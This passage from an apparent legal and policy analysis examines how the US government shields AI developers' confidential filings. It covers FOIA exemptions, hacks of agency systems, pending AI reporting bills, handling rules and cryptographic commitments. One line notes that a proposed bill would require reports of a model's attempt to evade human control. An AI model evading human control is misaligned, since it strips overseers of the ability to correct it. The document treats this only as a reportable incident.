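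A court applying Exemption 4 cannot weigh these arguments against each other. In *Public Citizen Health Research Group v. FDA* (1999), the D.C. Circuit considered a request for records about drugs that companies had stopped developing for health or safety reasons. The requester argued that disclosure would prevent harm to patients by keeping other companies from repeating the mistakes. The court replied that Congress had already balanced the public and private interests when it wrote the exemption, and that judges could not factor in the benefits of disclosure. *Argus Leader* emphasized the statute's text and gives no reason to expect a different answer now.

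The foreseeable-harm requirement does not change this, because a small but real commercial harm satisfies it, however much disclosure would benefit the public. Elsewhere, Congress has required agencies to weigh the public interest against the harm. Exemption 6 protects personal files only where disclosure would be a "clearly unwarranted" invasion of privacy, and the law passed after *Milner* requires the Secretary of Defense to consider the public interest before withholding infrastructure information.

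Officials have more discretion than judges to disclose information, at least when companies were compelled to submit it, because the Under Secretary could use the national-defense exception to publish a warning. The public might therefore be more likely to get an official warning from a mandatory survey than from a voluntary testing program.

Congress could adopt a different rule more easily before companies submit more information. Hattingh cites a 2002 decision in which the First Circuit struck down a Massachusetts law that would have let the state publish tobacco companies' ingredient lists to protect public health. The court found that Philip Morris had a reasonable expectation of secrecy even without an explicit promise, because American law had long allowed it to keep the ingredients secret. AI developers have had less time to form such expectations, but each confidential survey and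 testing agreement strengthens them.

### The three items compared

| Law | Training methods and total computation | Cluster address and chip count | Safety test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Section 705(d), compelled filing only | Forbids disclosure, subject to the national-defense exception | Same, but cannot stop a release that FOIA requires | Same, with a plausible case for using the exception |
| Exemption 3, based on section 705(d) | Doubtful in Washington, more promising in California | Same | Same |
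| Exemption 4, both versions | Very likely for methods, probable for an unpublished total | No for an announced address; probable for a private chip count in Washington, uncertain in California | Probable for unpublished details from the developer, doubtful for CAISI's own results |
| Trade Secrets Act, both versions | Forbids unauthorized release of what Exemption 4 covers | Same | Same |
| Exemption 1 | Unlikely | Possible for an analysis of weak points | Possible for details about weapons |
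| Exemption 2 | No | No | No |
| Exemption 7(F) | No | Only if compiled for law enforcement | Only if compiled for law enforcement |
| Narrower laws, voluntary filing only | Research-agreement law, if the agreement qualifies | Critical infrastructure law, for security information sent to Homeland Security | Research-agreement law for up to five years for CAISI's results; CISA 2015 for software flaws, but not for the virus test |

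## Breaches of government systems that hold company secrets

The laws in the previous sections restrain people whom the government has trusted with a company's information. A hacker who copies that information commits other crimes, such as computer fraud, but secrecy clauses do not secure an agency's network. Since 2023, hackers have read email at the Commerce Department, entered the system that held chemical plants' security plans, and reportedly broken into the office that reviews foreign investments. Trade groups raised this risk when BIS proposed in 2024 to collect reports from AI developers. Federal law requires agencies to protect their systems, but a company has few ways to recover its losses when an agency fails to do so.

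### The chemical-security filings

From 2007 to 2023, DHS required chemical plants to report on their defenses against terrorism. A plant that held more than a set amount of certain chemicals had to describe what it had and how it stored it. High-risk plants also filed an assessment of their weak points and a security plan. They sent the names and birth dates of workers and visitors so that DHS could check them against a terrorist watchlist. In a 2023 order, President Biden asked AI developers for similar information.

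The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), a part of DHS that shares its initials with CISA 2015, ran the filing system. An intruder had access from January 23 to 26, 2024, according to the letter CISA (2024) sent to companies. On January 19, CISA had ordered federal agencies to protect themselves against flaws in the remote-access product that the intruder used. A security researcher and a vendor alerted CISA on January 25 and 26, and the agency took the system offline.

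Nobody has established whether the intruder took anything. Grassley (2025), a letter from the chairman of the Senate Judiciary Committee, attaches the notice that DHS sent to Congress in April 2024. According to that notice, CISA had no evidence of theft but could not "disprove access or exfiltration with a high degree of confidence", because the system was old and gave investigators a limited view. CISA had encrypted the personal data. It found copies of the encryption keys in the same environment but believed that the intruder could not have seen them.

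In June, CISA gave the companies a more reassuring account. The agency wrote that the investigation had ended with no evidence of theft and that the keys had been hidden from the intruder. It did not mention the old system's blind spots. Investigators may have learned more between April and June, although Grassley was still asking in March 2025 whether anyone had taken data.

CISA was also slow to write to the companies. The trade press reported on March 8 that CISA had taken two systems offline. DHS decided on March 25 that the incident was "major" and told Congress four days later. CISA briefed industry groups, but it did not send the letter to companies until June 20, almost five months after it discovered the intrusion.

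DHS rated the risk to the 506,191 people whose personal details were in the system as moderate. It did not rate the risk to the plants in its notice, and wrote that much of the other information "may be publicly available". That is probably not true of assessments of the plants' weak points.

Congress let CISA's authority to require these filings expire on July 28, 2023, before the intrusion, according to CISA's *Chemical Security Assessment Tool (CSAT) Top-Screen Instructions*, but sixteen years of submissions stayed in the system. If BIS has kept the answers to the 2024 AI survey, they are in a similar position, because the executive order behind the survey has been revoked.

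CISA Gateway, the second system that CISA took offline, holds information about critical infrastructure. This matters to a developer considering whether to report under the 2002 law on critical infrastructure information, because CISA runs the program that receives those reports.

### The Treasury and its foreign-investment office

On December 8, 2024, a software vendor told the Treasury Department that hackers had used the vendor's remote-support service to reach Treasury employees' computers. The vendor had noticed suspicious activity six days earlier. The Treasury blamed hackers working for the Chinese government and told senators about the breach in a letter at the end of the month (NBC News, *U.S. Treasury says its computers were hacked by a Chinese ‘threat actor’*). It took the service offline and found no sign that the hackers still had access (AFP, *Treasury Department says a China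 state-sponsored cyberattack gained access to workstations*, 2024).

The Treasury first said that hackers had accessed several workstations and some unclassified documents, but it would not give the number of workstations or the kind of documents, according to Associated Press' *Treasury says Chinese hackers remotely accessed documents in 'major' cyber incident* (2024). In January, it emerged that the hackers had breached more than 400 computers and opened more than 3,000 files, according to an internal report described in CPA Practice Advisor's *Chinese Hackers Accessed Yellen’s Computer in Treasury Breach*, a republished Bloomberg story. They had also obtained usernames, passwords and material on investigations by CFIUS, the committee that reviews foreign investments.

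In *Chinese hackers breached US government office that assesses foreign investments*, Lyngaas reports that three officials confirmed the breach of the CFIUS office. The hackers also targeted the Treasury's sanctions office, according to SecurityWeek's *China Targeted Foreign Investment, Sanctions Offices in Treasury Hack*. The Treasury imposed sanctions on Yin Kecheng, a Shanghai-based hacker, in January 2025, and prosecutors announced charges against him in March.

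The DPA's strongest confidentiality clause covers CFIUS filings. An AI developer that raises money abroad may have to tell CFIUS about its technology, owners and government contracts. No public account appears to name a company whose filing the hackers copied, so the harm to business could be small. But a company comparing agencies by their confidentiality statutes would have ranked this office among the safest places to send its secrets.

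### Commerce Department email

In May 2023 hackers whom the U.S. government linked to China began reading email at about two dozen organizations that used Microsoft's online service. One of the accounts they accessed belonged to Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo, whose department was then tightening export controls on AI chips. The hackers had access for about a month before the State Department, another victim, noticed unusual activity and told Microsoft.

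The State Department could detect the intrusion because it paid for more detailed activity logs than many agencies had. Microsoft later gave more customers access to such logs at no extra charge. A government panel, the Cyber Safety Review Board, concluded in 2024 that the intrusion was preventable and blamed a series of errors by Microsoft. The hackers downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone. The board gave no comparable total for the Commerce Department.

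This was at least the third serious intrusion at the department in 17 years. In 2020, hackers linked to Russia read staff email at its telecommunications agency. In 2006, hackers working through Chinese servers got into BIS's own network.

### Banks, courts and stolen earnings reports

Four other breaches show what can happen to information that businesses file with the government:

| Target | What it held | What the hackers reached | Time to detection | What followed |
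|---|---|---|---|---|
| BIS's network, 2006 | Export licence files | Staff computers; the department found no evidence of stolen data | Unknown | BIS replaced hundreds of computers and restricted internet use for more than a month |
| Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) filing system, 2016 | Companies' financial reports before publication | Thousands of test filings | Up to five months, and almost another year to suspect illegal trading | Civil and criminal charges in 2019 |
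| Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, 2023–2025 | Confidential information on banks' finances | About 150,000 emails from about 100 accounts | About 20 months | Some large banks shared less information electronically |
| Federal courts' filing system, 2025 | Sealed documents, including business secrets | Sealed records, to an extent the courts have not published | Not published | Some courts returned to paper for sensitive filings |

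Companies often send the SEC a test version of an earnings announcement to check that its filing system will accept it. According to the SEC's 2019 complaint, a Ukrainian hacker copied these test filings and passed them to traders, who bought or sold shares in the few hours before the companies published their results. They traded ahead of at least 157 announcements and made at least $4.1 million.

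A file of AI reports could also attract thieves who want to trade on stolen information. The quarterly notices that BIS proposed in 2024 would have revealed companies' plans for large training runs and clusters. Several companies that train large models are publicly traded, as are their main chip suppliers. Someone who learned that a developer had postponed a large cluster before the news was public could bet against the supplier's stock without understanding AI.

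JPMorgan Chase and BNY reportedly cut back what they sent their regulator electronically after the email breach, even though banks cannot refuse supervision. Sharing information with CAISI is voluntary, so an AI company that lost confidence in CAISI's security could stop doing it.

### Leaked staff records and insiders

On October 28, 2026, the leak site Distributed Denial of Secrets published internal records on more than 41,000 DHS employees and contractors. Starks (2026) reported in *Leak site publishes data on more than 41,000 DHS employees* that an activist group calling itself the Department of Peace had passed the records to a Swiss hacker and journalist. The group had allegedly breached an identity service. The records include details about officials who work in surveillance and human intelligence, according to Reuters' *Leak website releases data on thousands of US Homeland Security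 employees* (2026). DHS said it was "aware of a potential breach", according to The Washington Post's *Hackers identify thousands of DHS employees in massive data breach* (2026).

The early reports describe staff records, not business filings, so the danger for companies is indirect. DiMolfetta (2026) reports in *DHS leak exposes contact information on intelligence personnel* that spies or criminals could use the details to identify intelligence officials and send them messages that look legitimate. The same trick would work on the officials who handle companies' reports about cyber threats and infrastructure.

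The leak also shows that the secrecy laws can do little after a theft. Section 705(d) forbids "any person" to publish what it covers, so a prosecutor might try to use it against a leak site that posted AI survey answers. But in *Bartnicki v. Vopper* (2001), the Supreme Court protected a radio host who broadcast an illegally recorded phone call about a public issue, because he had played no part in the recording. A site that published a developer's alarming test results could make the same argument, though the argument would be weaker for a list of security measures.

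Agency employees and contractors can take confidential records without breaking into a system. In 2018 a New York jury convicted Allison Aytes, a former employee of the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, of stealing confidential parts of large banks' "living wills", the plans they file to explain how they could be wound up in a crisis. She had been looking for work at banks. Charles Littlejohn, a contractor for the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), took tax records of President Trump and thousands of other wealthy people and gave them to journalists. The IRS eventually counted more than 400,000 affected taxpayers, most of them businesses.

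Littlejohn received a five-year sentence in 2024 under the tax code. The Trade Secrets Act probably would not have covered him, because he was a contractor.

It can also be hard to establish whether insiders misused data. In 2025 Daniel Berulis, a computer security worker at the National Labor Relations Board, told Congress that about 10 gigabytes of data had left the board's network after the arrival of staff from the Department of Government Efficiency, President Trump's cost-cutting group. The board's case files contain companies' confidential information and the names of witnesses. The board said that it had not given the group access and that its own investigation had found no breach.

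### What industry told BIS in 2024

In its Federal Register proposal, BIS relied on email for the quarterly notices, postponed choosing a format for the detailed answers, and included no plan for storing either. It asked commenters for suggestions instead of giving them a design to criticize.

The trade groups complained mainly about the cost of quarterly reporting, but they also worried about security. The Software & Information Industry Association (SIIA, 2024) cited "recent breaches affecting government-held information". It objected to the use of email, especially the practice of sending an encrypted attachment in one message and its password in another, because anyone who breaks into the inbox gets both. Hackers had broken into the Commerce Secretary's inbox the year before.

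SIIA wanted BIS to keep the data in an isolated environment, control who could see it and make it hard to copy out. It suggested one of CISA's online portals as a model. That portal was separate from the system that held the chemical filings, but the breach at CISA nine months earlier showed that weaknesses in surrounding equipment can expose a portal.

CCIA, another technology trade group, asked BIS to publish its security protocols and to use something safer than email (*Comments of the Computer & Communications Industry Association*, 2024). Both groups also urged BIS to collect no more than it needed. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) asked only that the reports be confidential, secure and exempt from FOIA.

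CCIA also wanted the rule to state that the reports were exempt from FOIA, but only Congress can create an exemption.

Advocacy groups that supported mandatory reporting disagreed on how much information BIS should hold. The Center for AI Policy's *Comment on BIS Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced AI Models* (2024) suggested an encrypted file-sharing platform. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks, wanted BIS to collect considerably more. Its *Input on Federal AI Reporting Requirements* (Chaudhry, 2024) asked for all raw data from red-team tests and a registry of large groups of advanced chips, down to the individual processors.

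Chaudhry had a good reason to want the raw data, because companies usually report average results, and a single rare answer about biological weapons could matter more than the average. But that rare answer is also what a thief would most like to find. SIIA objected separately that BIS might receive more data than it could usefully analyze.

### Whether a central file creates a new target

The Congressional Research Service has warned that a federal store of sensitive model details could attract attackers. The opposing view is that AI developers and cloud providers are already targets. In 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and read employees' discussions of its technology. In January 2026 a California jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of stealing files about the company's AI chips and data centers to benefit China. The Commerce Department email theft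 also began with a failure at a cloud provider.

These cases show that companies are vulnerable too, but a second copy of their secrets at an agency still adds risk. As a hypothetical example, suppose that each of ten developers, and an agency with files on all ten, has a 5 percent chance of a serious breach in a given year. On average, breaches at the developers would expose 0.5 companies a year (10 x 0.05). The agency's files would add another 0.5 (0.05 x 10), doubling the total, and a breach there would expose all ten companies at once. An agency with much better security than the companies would add much less risk.

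The risk depends more on whether the file would give a thief anything that the companies' own systems would not. It would not contain model weights, because BIS did not propose to collect them, so a thief who wanted the model would still have to steal it from the developer. The address of an announced cluster is already public. Training methods fall somewhere in between, since the developer's own records are more detailed than any survey answer, but a good summary could save a rival months of reading.

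No developer has a description of its competitors' security measures, but the government's file would describe them all, so a thief could compare them and pick the weakest. A saboteur could also use the file, because it would cover physical protections. The argument against creating a central target is therefore strongest for the information BIS wanted so it could judge whether developers were secure. BIS could reply that a survey might reveal a dangerous weakness in time to fix it. But this would help only if someone acted on the answers, and the risk would remain for as long as BIS kept them.

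### What agencies must do

The Federal Information Security Modernization Act of 2014 (FISMA) makes the head of each agency responsible for protecting its information in proportion to the harm a breach could cause. The duty extends to information that contractors hold for the agency. Under standards from NIST, the laboratory that houses CAISI, agencies rate each system as low, moderate or high impact and choose security controls to match. A high rating means a breach could have a "severe or catastrophic" effect.

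The agency chooses the rating, and a company that submits information has no formal say in it. Inspectors general evaluate agencies' security programs every year, and DHS can order civilian agencies to fix particular flaws. FISMA doesn't cover courts, so it doesn't protect secrets that a company files under seal in a reverse-FOIA suit.

An agency must notify Congress within seven days of concluding that a major incident has occurred, and White House guidance calls for a fuller report within 30 days. DHS took two months to reach that conclusion in the chemical case, so it met the seven-day deadline even though Congress did not get formal notice until late March. An incident is major if it is likely to cause demonstrable harm to national security, the economy or certain other public interests, or if it involves the personal data of at least 100,000 people. A theft of AI companies' security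 plans would probably qualify on the first ground, but officials would have to judge the likely harm rather than just count the people affected.

Agencies must also notify individuals whose personal information a breach has exposed, but FISMA does not require them to tell a company that someone has stolen its trade secrets. CISA wrote to the chemical companies "out of an abundance of caution", and mostly to ask them to notify their workers, voluntarily and without compensation.

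### What a company can recover

FISMA does not let companies sue. People whose personal data the government loses can rely on the Privacy Act instead. In 2015 the Office of Personnel Management disclosed that hackers had stolen records on more than 21 million people, and in 2019 the D.C. Circuit allowed a lawsuit to proceed because the agency had allegedly ignored years of warnings from its inspector general. The government and a contractor agreed in 2022 to settle for $63 million. But the Privacy Act protects only individual citizens and permanent residents, so a developer could not use it.

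A company could instead claim negligence under the Federal Tort Claims Act. In *Jerome Stevens*, the case about the FDA's website, the government argued unsuccessfully that its conduct was discretionary. That argument would be stronger after a hack, because officials have to decide how to spend a limited security budget. The company would need to find a specific instruction that the agency disobeyed, such as a DHS order to disconnect a faulty product by a certain date. The Supreme Court held in *Berkovitz v. United States* (1988) that officials have no discretion to ignore such an instruction. FISMA's general duty to protect information in proportion to risk probably would not be specific enough.

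Even then, the company would have to show that state law would make a private business liable for failing to stop a thief. It would also have to prove that the thief got the secret from the agency and not from the company's own network. That could be difficult if, as with the chemical filings, the agency cannot tell what the intruder saw.

A takings claim looks weaker still. In *St. Bernard Parish v. United States* (2018), a case about flooding after Hurricane Katrina, the Federal Circuit held that the government can be liable for a taking only for what it does, not for what it fails to do. Leaving a server unprotected will usually count as a failure to act. The company might argue that compelling it to hand over the secret was an act, but that act alone did not disclose the secret to anyone else.

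Private defendants may be easier to sue. In the personnel records case, the D.C. Circuit refused to extend the government's immunity to the contractor, KeyPoint. A developer could sue a vendor whose carelessness let a hacker into an agency, although the two would usually have no contract. Under the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016, the developer could also sue a rival that used the information knowing it was stolen. A court order would stop an American competitor but would probably have little effect on a foreign intelligence service.

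Congress has written a more generous rule for tax returns. If an IRS employee wrongly discloses a return, even through negligence, the taxpayer, whether an individual or a company, can recover $1,000 per disclosure or actual losses, whichever is greater. No comparable law covers the information AI developers give to BIS or CAISI.

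## Proposals for restricted handling of sensitive AI submissions

A company can recover little after someone steals its secrets from an agency, so most proposals try to limit who can read the information or how much of it the government holds. Several bills in Congress would add confidentiality clauses to new AI reporting laws. Agencies could also apply their handling rules for nuclear and energy secrets, or inspect the most sensitive records without taking copies. Many of these changes would make it harder for outsiders to scrutinize the government. In December 2026, for example, the public learned that AI companies had been privately reporting weaknesses in encryption to the National Security Agency (NSA).

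### FOIA exemptions in AI reporting bills

The *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026), a bill by Representative Nathaniel Moran, has one of the fullest confidentiality clauses. Developers of models that the Commerce Department designates would have seven days to report events such as the theft of model weights or a model's attempt to evade human control. Their reports would be "exempt from disclosure under paragraph (3)(B)" of FOIA's list of exemptions, a citation that satisfies the 2009 rule on new secrecy statutes. The bill would also override state and local disclosure laws.

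The clause would spare the department the usual Exemption 4 disputes over whether a report is commercial, private and harmful to release.

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a House bill by Representative Jay Obernolte (H.R. 9925, according to the bill tracker PolicyRisk), would collect more information but protect less of it. The largest developers would have to hire licensed "independent verification organizations" to assess their control of catastrophic risks at least every six months. The assessments and supporting materials would be "exempt from disclosure under section 552 of title 5", which is all of FOIA. Because the clause does not name Exemption 3, a requester could argue that it fails the 2009 rule. The government could reply that a later Congress may override an earlier one. Adding "(b)(3)" to the clause would avoid the argument.

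A more serious gap is that the bill's exemption covers only these assessments. Developers would also have to send the Commerce Department incident reports within 72 hours, summaries of the risks from their internal use of models (normally every three months), and complete copies of documents they publish with redactions. The department would have to limit access to the incident reports and risk summaries to staff with "a specific need to know the information". That rule does not clearly exempt the reports and summaries from FOIA, so the department would probably rely on Exemption 4 to withhold them.

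State attorneys general could also opt in to receive the incident reports and assessments. The FRONTIER Act does not exempt their copies from state public-records laws, so a newspaper could request them from the participating state with the weakest protection for business secrets.

Another bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), by Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, has no confidentiality clause. It would let the Energy Department demand a developer's code, training data and model weights, with fines of at least $1 million a day for refusing. The bill does call for classified testing, and the Trade Secrets Act would protect much of the rest.

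The *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026), which Representative Bob Latta offered in June, would let AI companies agree to delay a dangerous model if they first notified the Attorney General and the Federal Trade Commission. The agencies would have to withhold the notices "without discretion", along with any information derived from a notice that would reveal its substance. This wording is the best drafting for protecting the government's own analysis of what a company submitted, which Exemption 4 often does not cover. A law for CAISI could use the same words, though it would have to mention CAISI's own test results separately.

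Blanket exemptions can hide too much. Moran's clause covers everything a developer submits, including facts that would embarrass the company without helping a rival or an attacker. Its defenders can answer that an agency needs companies to be candid because it often cannot tell when a mandatory report leaves something out. That is a good reason to protect the report itself, but a weaker reason to hide the fact that an incident happened, which a separate public notice could disclose.

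### Limits on use and onward sharing

OpenAI asked BIS in 2024 to limit how the government could use the company's answers, but section 705(d) contains no such limit. Moran's bill would bar federal, state and local governments from using a report to regulate the developer or bring an enforcement action against it, and would bar anyone from using the report as evidence against the developer in court. The Commerce Department could share the report with other agencies, including intelligence and law enforcement agencies, but the same limits would apply to any recipient.

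A developer might try to exploit this protection by reporting its worst conduct first. The bill partly prevents that, because the developer would remain liable for anything investigators could prove from independent evidence. But investigators would have to show that their evidence was independent, which might require separate teams for incident response and enforcement. Agencies could still use a report to respond to a danger or enforce the reporting duty itself.

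The ban on using reports "to regulate" seems too broad, because incident reports may be the best evidence of which safety rules are needed. The exception for preventing risks might let officials use the reports to write such rules, but a developer could dispute that reading. CISA 2015's approach is better because it restricts enforcement but still allows some rulemaking.

### Penalties that reach contractors

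The Trade Secrets Act probably does not cover contractors. A 2002 law solved this problem for confidential statistical information by letting an agency appoint contractors and outside researchers as its "agents" if they agree in writing to follow its rules. An employee or agent who willfully discloses protected information faces up to five years in prison and a fine of up to $250,000. A law on AI reports could apply the same rule to everyone who stores or analyzes them.

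Neither House bill would make leaking a crime. Moran's bill allows civil penalties of up to $2 million for violations, but the surrounding provisions suggest that these penalties are meant for developers. Under the FRONTIER Act, a verifier's subcontractors would have the same confidentiality duties as the verifier, and a verifier that broke its duties could lose its licence.

Heavier penalties for disclosure might silence whistleblowers or lead nervous officials to withhold everything. Congress could reduce both risks by punishing only willful disclosure and expressly protecting reports to inspectors general and congressional committees. But penalties only help against insiders, since a prison sentence would not deter a foreign hacker.

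### California's SB 53

California has already combined AI reporting with a public-records exemption. SB 53, a 2025 law that took effect on January 1, 2026, requires developers of the most advanced models to report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally within 15 days. The largest developers must also send the office summaries of the risks from using their models internally. The law exempts both kinds of report, along with certain whistleblower reports, from the California Public Records Act.

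The FRONTIER Act copies much of SB 53, including the need-to-know rule, but it leaves out the exemption for incident reports and internal-use summaries. It would also bar states from enforcing their own laws on such reporting. Companies' reports to a federal agency could therefore have less protection than similar reports now have in California.

SB 53 also requires developers to submit less information than the federal bill would. A developer that redacts a published safety document must keep the unredacted version for five years but does not have to file it with the state. The federal bill would require the developer to send the unredacted version to the Commerce Department.

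California officials may share incident reports with the federal government after considering the risks to trade secrets and security, but California's exemption does not protect the federal copy. FOIA would govern that copy, and a state law cannot qualify under Exemption 3. The federal agency could use Exemption 4, which treats a state government as a "person", but it would have to prove every element of that exemption.

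### Handling rules for other sensitive information

A confidentiality clause does not tell officials where to keep a document. Three existing sets of rules do, all for unclassified information:

| Rules | Marking | Who may see the information | Storage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controlled unclassified information (CUI) | "CUI" or "CONTROLLED" on each page, and the name of the agency responsible | Anyone with a lawful government purpose, unless a law is stricter | Behind at least one physical barrier, such as a locked drawer; on systems with at least moderate security |
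| Nuclear safeguards information | "Safeguards Information" at the top and bottom of each page; a first page with the responsible official's name, the date and a warning about penalties | People who need to know and pass a background check, normally with fingerprints | In a locked security container when unattended; on computers that unauthorized people cannot reach through a network |
| Critical energy infrastructure information | A label on the protected pages, a written justification and a separate public version | Officials who need it, and outsiders who show a need and sign a nondisclosure agreement | In a secure place, with access only for authorized recipients |

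President Obama created the CUI program in 2010 to replace more than 100 different labels, such as "for official use only". BIS and CAISI could apply it to AI reports without a new law. Contractors that hold CUI must usually meet security standards from NIST. The Defense Department estimated that a larger contractor would pay about $118,000 for each three-year cycle of outside assessment, plus the cost of the security itself.

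Treating the submissions as Controlled Unclassified Information (CUI) would standardize how agencies handle them but add little legal protection. An agency cannot refuse a FOIA request solely because a document has a CUI label, and the CUI program has no criminal penalties of its own. Its access rule is also loose for a document as sensitive as a comparison of every developer's security measures, since many officials could claim a lawful purpose for reading it. If Congress wrote stricter handling rules into an AI law, agencies would apply those rules under the program instead.

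The nuclear rules fit that comparison much better, because they protect security plans for nuclear plants. Congress authorized them in 1980, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission relies on the statute to refuse FOIA requests under Exemption 3. The penalties apply to "any person", including contractors.

These rules would make analysis slow and expensive. CAISI would have to run background checks on outside experts, and its staff could not use ordinary networked tools, including most AI systems, to study the reports. The rules seem reasonable for a few documents about physical defenses, but excessive for every survey answer. In the nuclear law, Congress guarded against overuse by telling the commission to apply the minimum restrictions needed, requiring quarterly reports on what it was withholding and why, and barring it from using the secrecy power to withhold the routes and quantities of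 nuclear waste shipments.

The energy rules are the most open. In 2015, Congress wrote a FOIA exemption for sensitive information about the electric grid, which the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) administers. Each designation of protected information lasts up to five years unless FERC renews it. A researcher who needs a protected document can request it under a nondisclosure agreement, which comes close to Morten's "bounded gardens".

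Agencies can use confidentiality rules to hide failures. In 2019, FERC staff proposed publishing the names of utilities that had broken cybersecurity rules. Utilities warned that hackers would use the information, and in 2020 the staff dropped the plan and decided to keep the penalty notices fully confidential. An AI law could avoid this by requiring the agency to publish violators' names once they had fixed the weakness.

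### Summaries and ranges

Collecting less detailed information limits what the government can leak or lose. Under a 1986 law on chemical emergencies, companies that store hazardous chemicals may report the amounts in ranges, so firefighters know roughly what to expect. An AI developer could similarly report the computation used to develop a model to the nearest power of ten, the number of chips it has in broad ranges, and a computing cluster's region instead of its address.

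Ranges are enough when officials only need to know whether a company has crossed a threshold. *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI* (DiMolfetta, 2026) describes a plan from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation to give the government a closer look at AI's role in developing new models. Ranges may also suit this kind of reporting, since a company could give some of the information as a rough percentage.

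Reporting chip counts as ranges makes discrepancies hard to find. If ten developers each reported between 100,000 and 200,000 chips, the government would know only that the total was between one and two million. A company with 150,000 chips could secretly send 40,000 abroad and still report the same range. An agency could reduce the problem by reserving the right to ask for exact figures when other evidence, such as a cluster's electricity use, did not match the range.

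Summaries of safety tests are riskier, because averages can hide a rare dangerous answer. Officials could instead examine the raw data without taking a copy.

### Inspection on the developer's premises

The DPA lets the government inspect a company's books and premises, so BIS could read a developer's records on site without new legislation. The FRONTIER Act would use a similar method for annual audits by private firms. The developer could require auditors to work on its premises and could restrict their notes and copies.

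Nuclear inspectors have worked this way for decades. Under the International Atomic Energy Agency's standard inspection agreement, a country may keep especially sensitive design information on its own premises as long as inspectors can re-examine it there.

On-site inspection would also keep a developer's records out of reach of FOIA requests if inspectors read them at the developer's office and left them there. In *Forsham v. Harris* (1980), the Supreme Court held that data on diabetes treatments collected by researchers with a federal grant were not agency records because the government had never obtained them, even though it had a right to. The inspectors' own notes and reports would be agency records, so the agency would still need an exemption to withhold them.

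On-site inspection would require technically skilled government inspectors who could travel, and they could not easily compare two companies' records. The developer would also control the room and could change a file between visits. An agency could keep a sealed copy to detect changes, but it would then have to store the sensitive file itself. A digital fingerprint of the file would also let the agency detect changes, without revealing the file's contents.

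### Storage by a trusted third party

An outside organization could hold the records and tell the government only what it needs to know. NASA has done this for aviation since 1976. Pilots and air traffic controllers report safety problems to NASA, which removes their names before the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) sees the reports. The FAA generally cannot use the reports to punish the people who filed them, except in cases of accidents and crimes.

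Under the FRONTIER Act, developers would hire private companies as verifiers, which would see complete records and send their assessments to the developer and the Commerce Department at the same time. Because the developers they examine would pay them, verifiers would have a reason to be lenient. The bill tries to counter this with licensing, conflict-of-interest rules and the power to revoke a verifier's licence if models it approved turn out to be unsafe.

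Who hires the third party also affects whether FOIA applies. Since 2007, the Act has covered records that an agency's contractor maintains for records management. If BIS paid a company to store AI reports, a newspaper could still request them. Files that a verifier kept for a developer would probably fall outside the Act until the government obtained them.

A third party is one more target for hackers, and it may have weaker security than the developer or the government. To reduce this risk, the developer could encrypt the file and split the key into three shares, one each for itself, the agency and the third party, so that any two shares would open it. Someone who hacked only the third party could not read the file. But the developer and the third party could open it without telling the government, and the agency might lose access in an emergency if neither of them cooperated.

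### Cryptographic commitments

A cryptographic commitment lets a developer fix what a record contains without showing it to anyone. The developer first adds a long random number, r, to the record, m. It then runs both through a hash function, a public procedure that turns any file into a short fingerprint:

c = H(r, m)

The developer gives the agency only the fingerprint, c. If the agency later needs to check the record, the developer reveals r and m, and the agency recomputes the fingerprint. A match shows that the developer has not changed the record. With SHA-256, a common hash function, finding two different records with the same fingerprint should take about 2^128 attempts, far more than any computer could make.

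The random number prevents people from guessing the record's contents. Without it, someone who knew the record contained only a chip count below one million could compute the fingerprint of every possible count in about a second and see which one matched.

A developer can also commit to many records at once and reveal only one. It arranges the records' fingerprints in pairs, computes a fingerprint of each pair, and repeats this until a single fingerprint remains. For 1,024 records, it could prove that one belonged to the set by revealing that record and ten fingerprints. Yonadav Shavit, a computer scientist, proposed in 2023 that AI chips save fingerprints of a model's weights during training. Inspectors could later check whether the developer's account of a training run matched these fingerprints.

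A commitment cannot show that the original record was true, because a developer could commit to a false chip count. But the developer could not change its account later, so an inspection or a whistleblower could expose the lie. It might also refuse to open the commitment or claim to have lost the file, so a law would need to require companies to keep both the record and the random number.

Fingerprints take almost no computing power or storage. Their main drawback is that officials do not see the underlying records, so they cannot act on a danger described in them. Commitments therefore suit records that the government may need to verify later, such as training logs, but not urgent warnings.

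### The 2026 cryptography findings

Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed in a joint statement on December 5 (Anthropic, 2026) that researchers testing unreleased models at each company had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies wrote that the weaknesses were not an immediate threat to the public and did not affect NIST's post-quantum standards, which are designed to withstand quantum computers. This is also reassuring for cryptographic commitments, since one of those standards is built on hash functions.

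The companies reported the weaknesses to the government and consulted it "on what to disclose and when". They restricted access to the findings and decided not to publish their methods or exact discovery dates. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that the companies told both the NSA and CAISI, and that the matter stayed secret for months.

Neither the joint statement nor VandeHei's article mentions a statute, so it is unclear which laws protect the reports. CISA 2015 might cover them because it protects information about security flaws. The government could also classify its own analysis, but classification would not cover the companies' own copies of the reports. Whether those copies stay secret depends mainly on the companies.

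The government has tried to restrict cryptography research before. In 1978 it imposed a secrecy order on a cipher device that George Davida, a Wisconsin computer scientist, had tried to patent, then withdrew the order after protests. In 1981 a panel of academics recommended, over Davida's dissent, that researchers voluntarily show the NSA their cryptography papers before publication.

Informal restriction has advantages in an emergency. The companies could warn the government without waiting for a new law, and few people needed to know the details. Naming the affected algorithm might show hostile researchers where to look. The companies are moving their own systems to the new standards by the first half of 2027, and the secrecy gives them and others time to do so.

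The arrangement, however, depends on everyone continuing to cooperate. Faisal (2026), in *NSA Weighs Security Clearances for AI Code-Breaking*, relays a Reuters report that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all paused cryptography research at the NSA's request, though VandeHei found it unclear whether all three had. The NSA is also considering requiring security clearances for sensitive code-breaking work, and it wants to see significant findings first. Those rules would make the secrecy more reliable, but they could exclude independent cryptographers who might check the findings or repair the systems.

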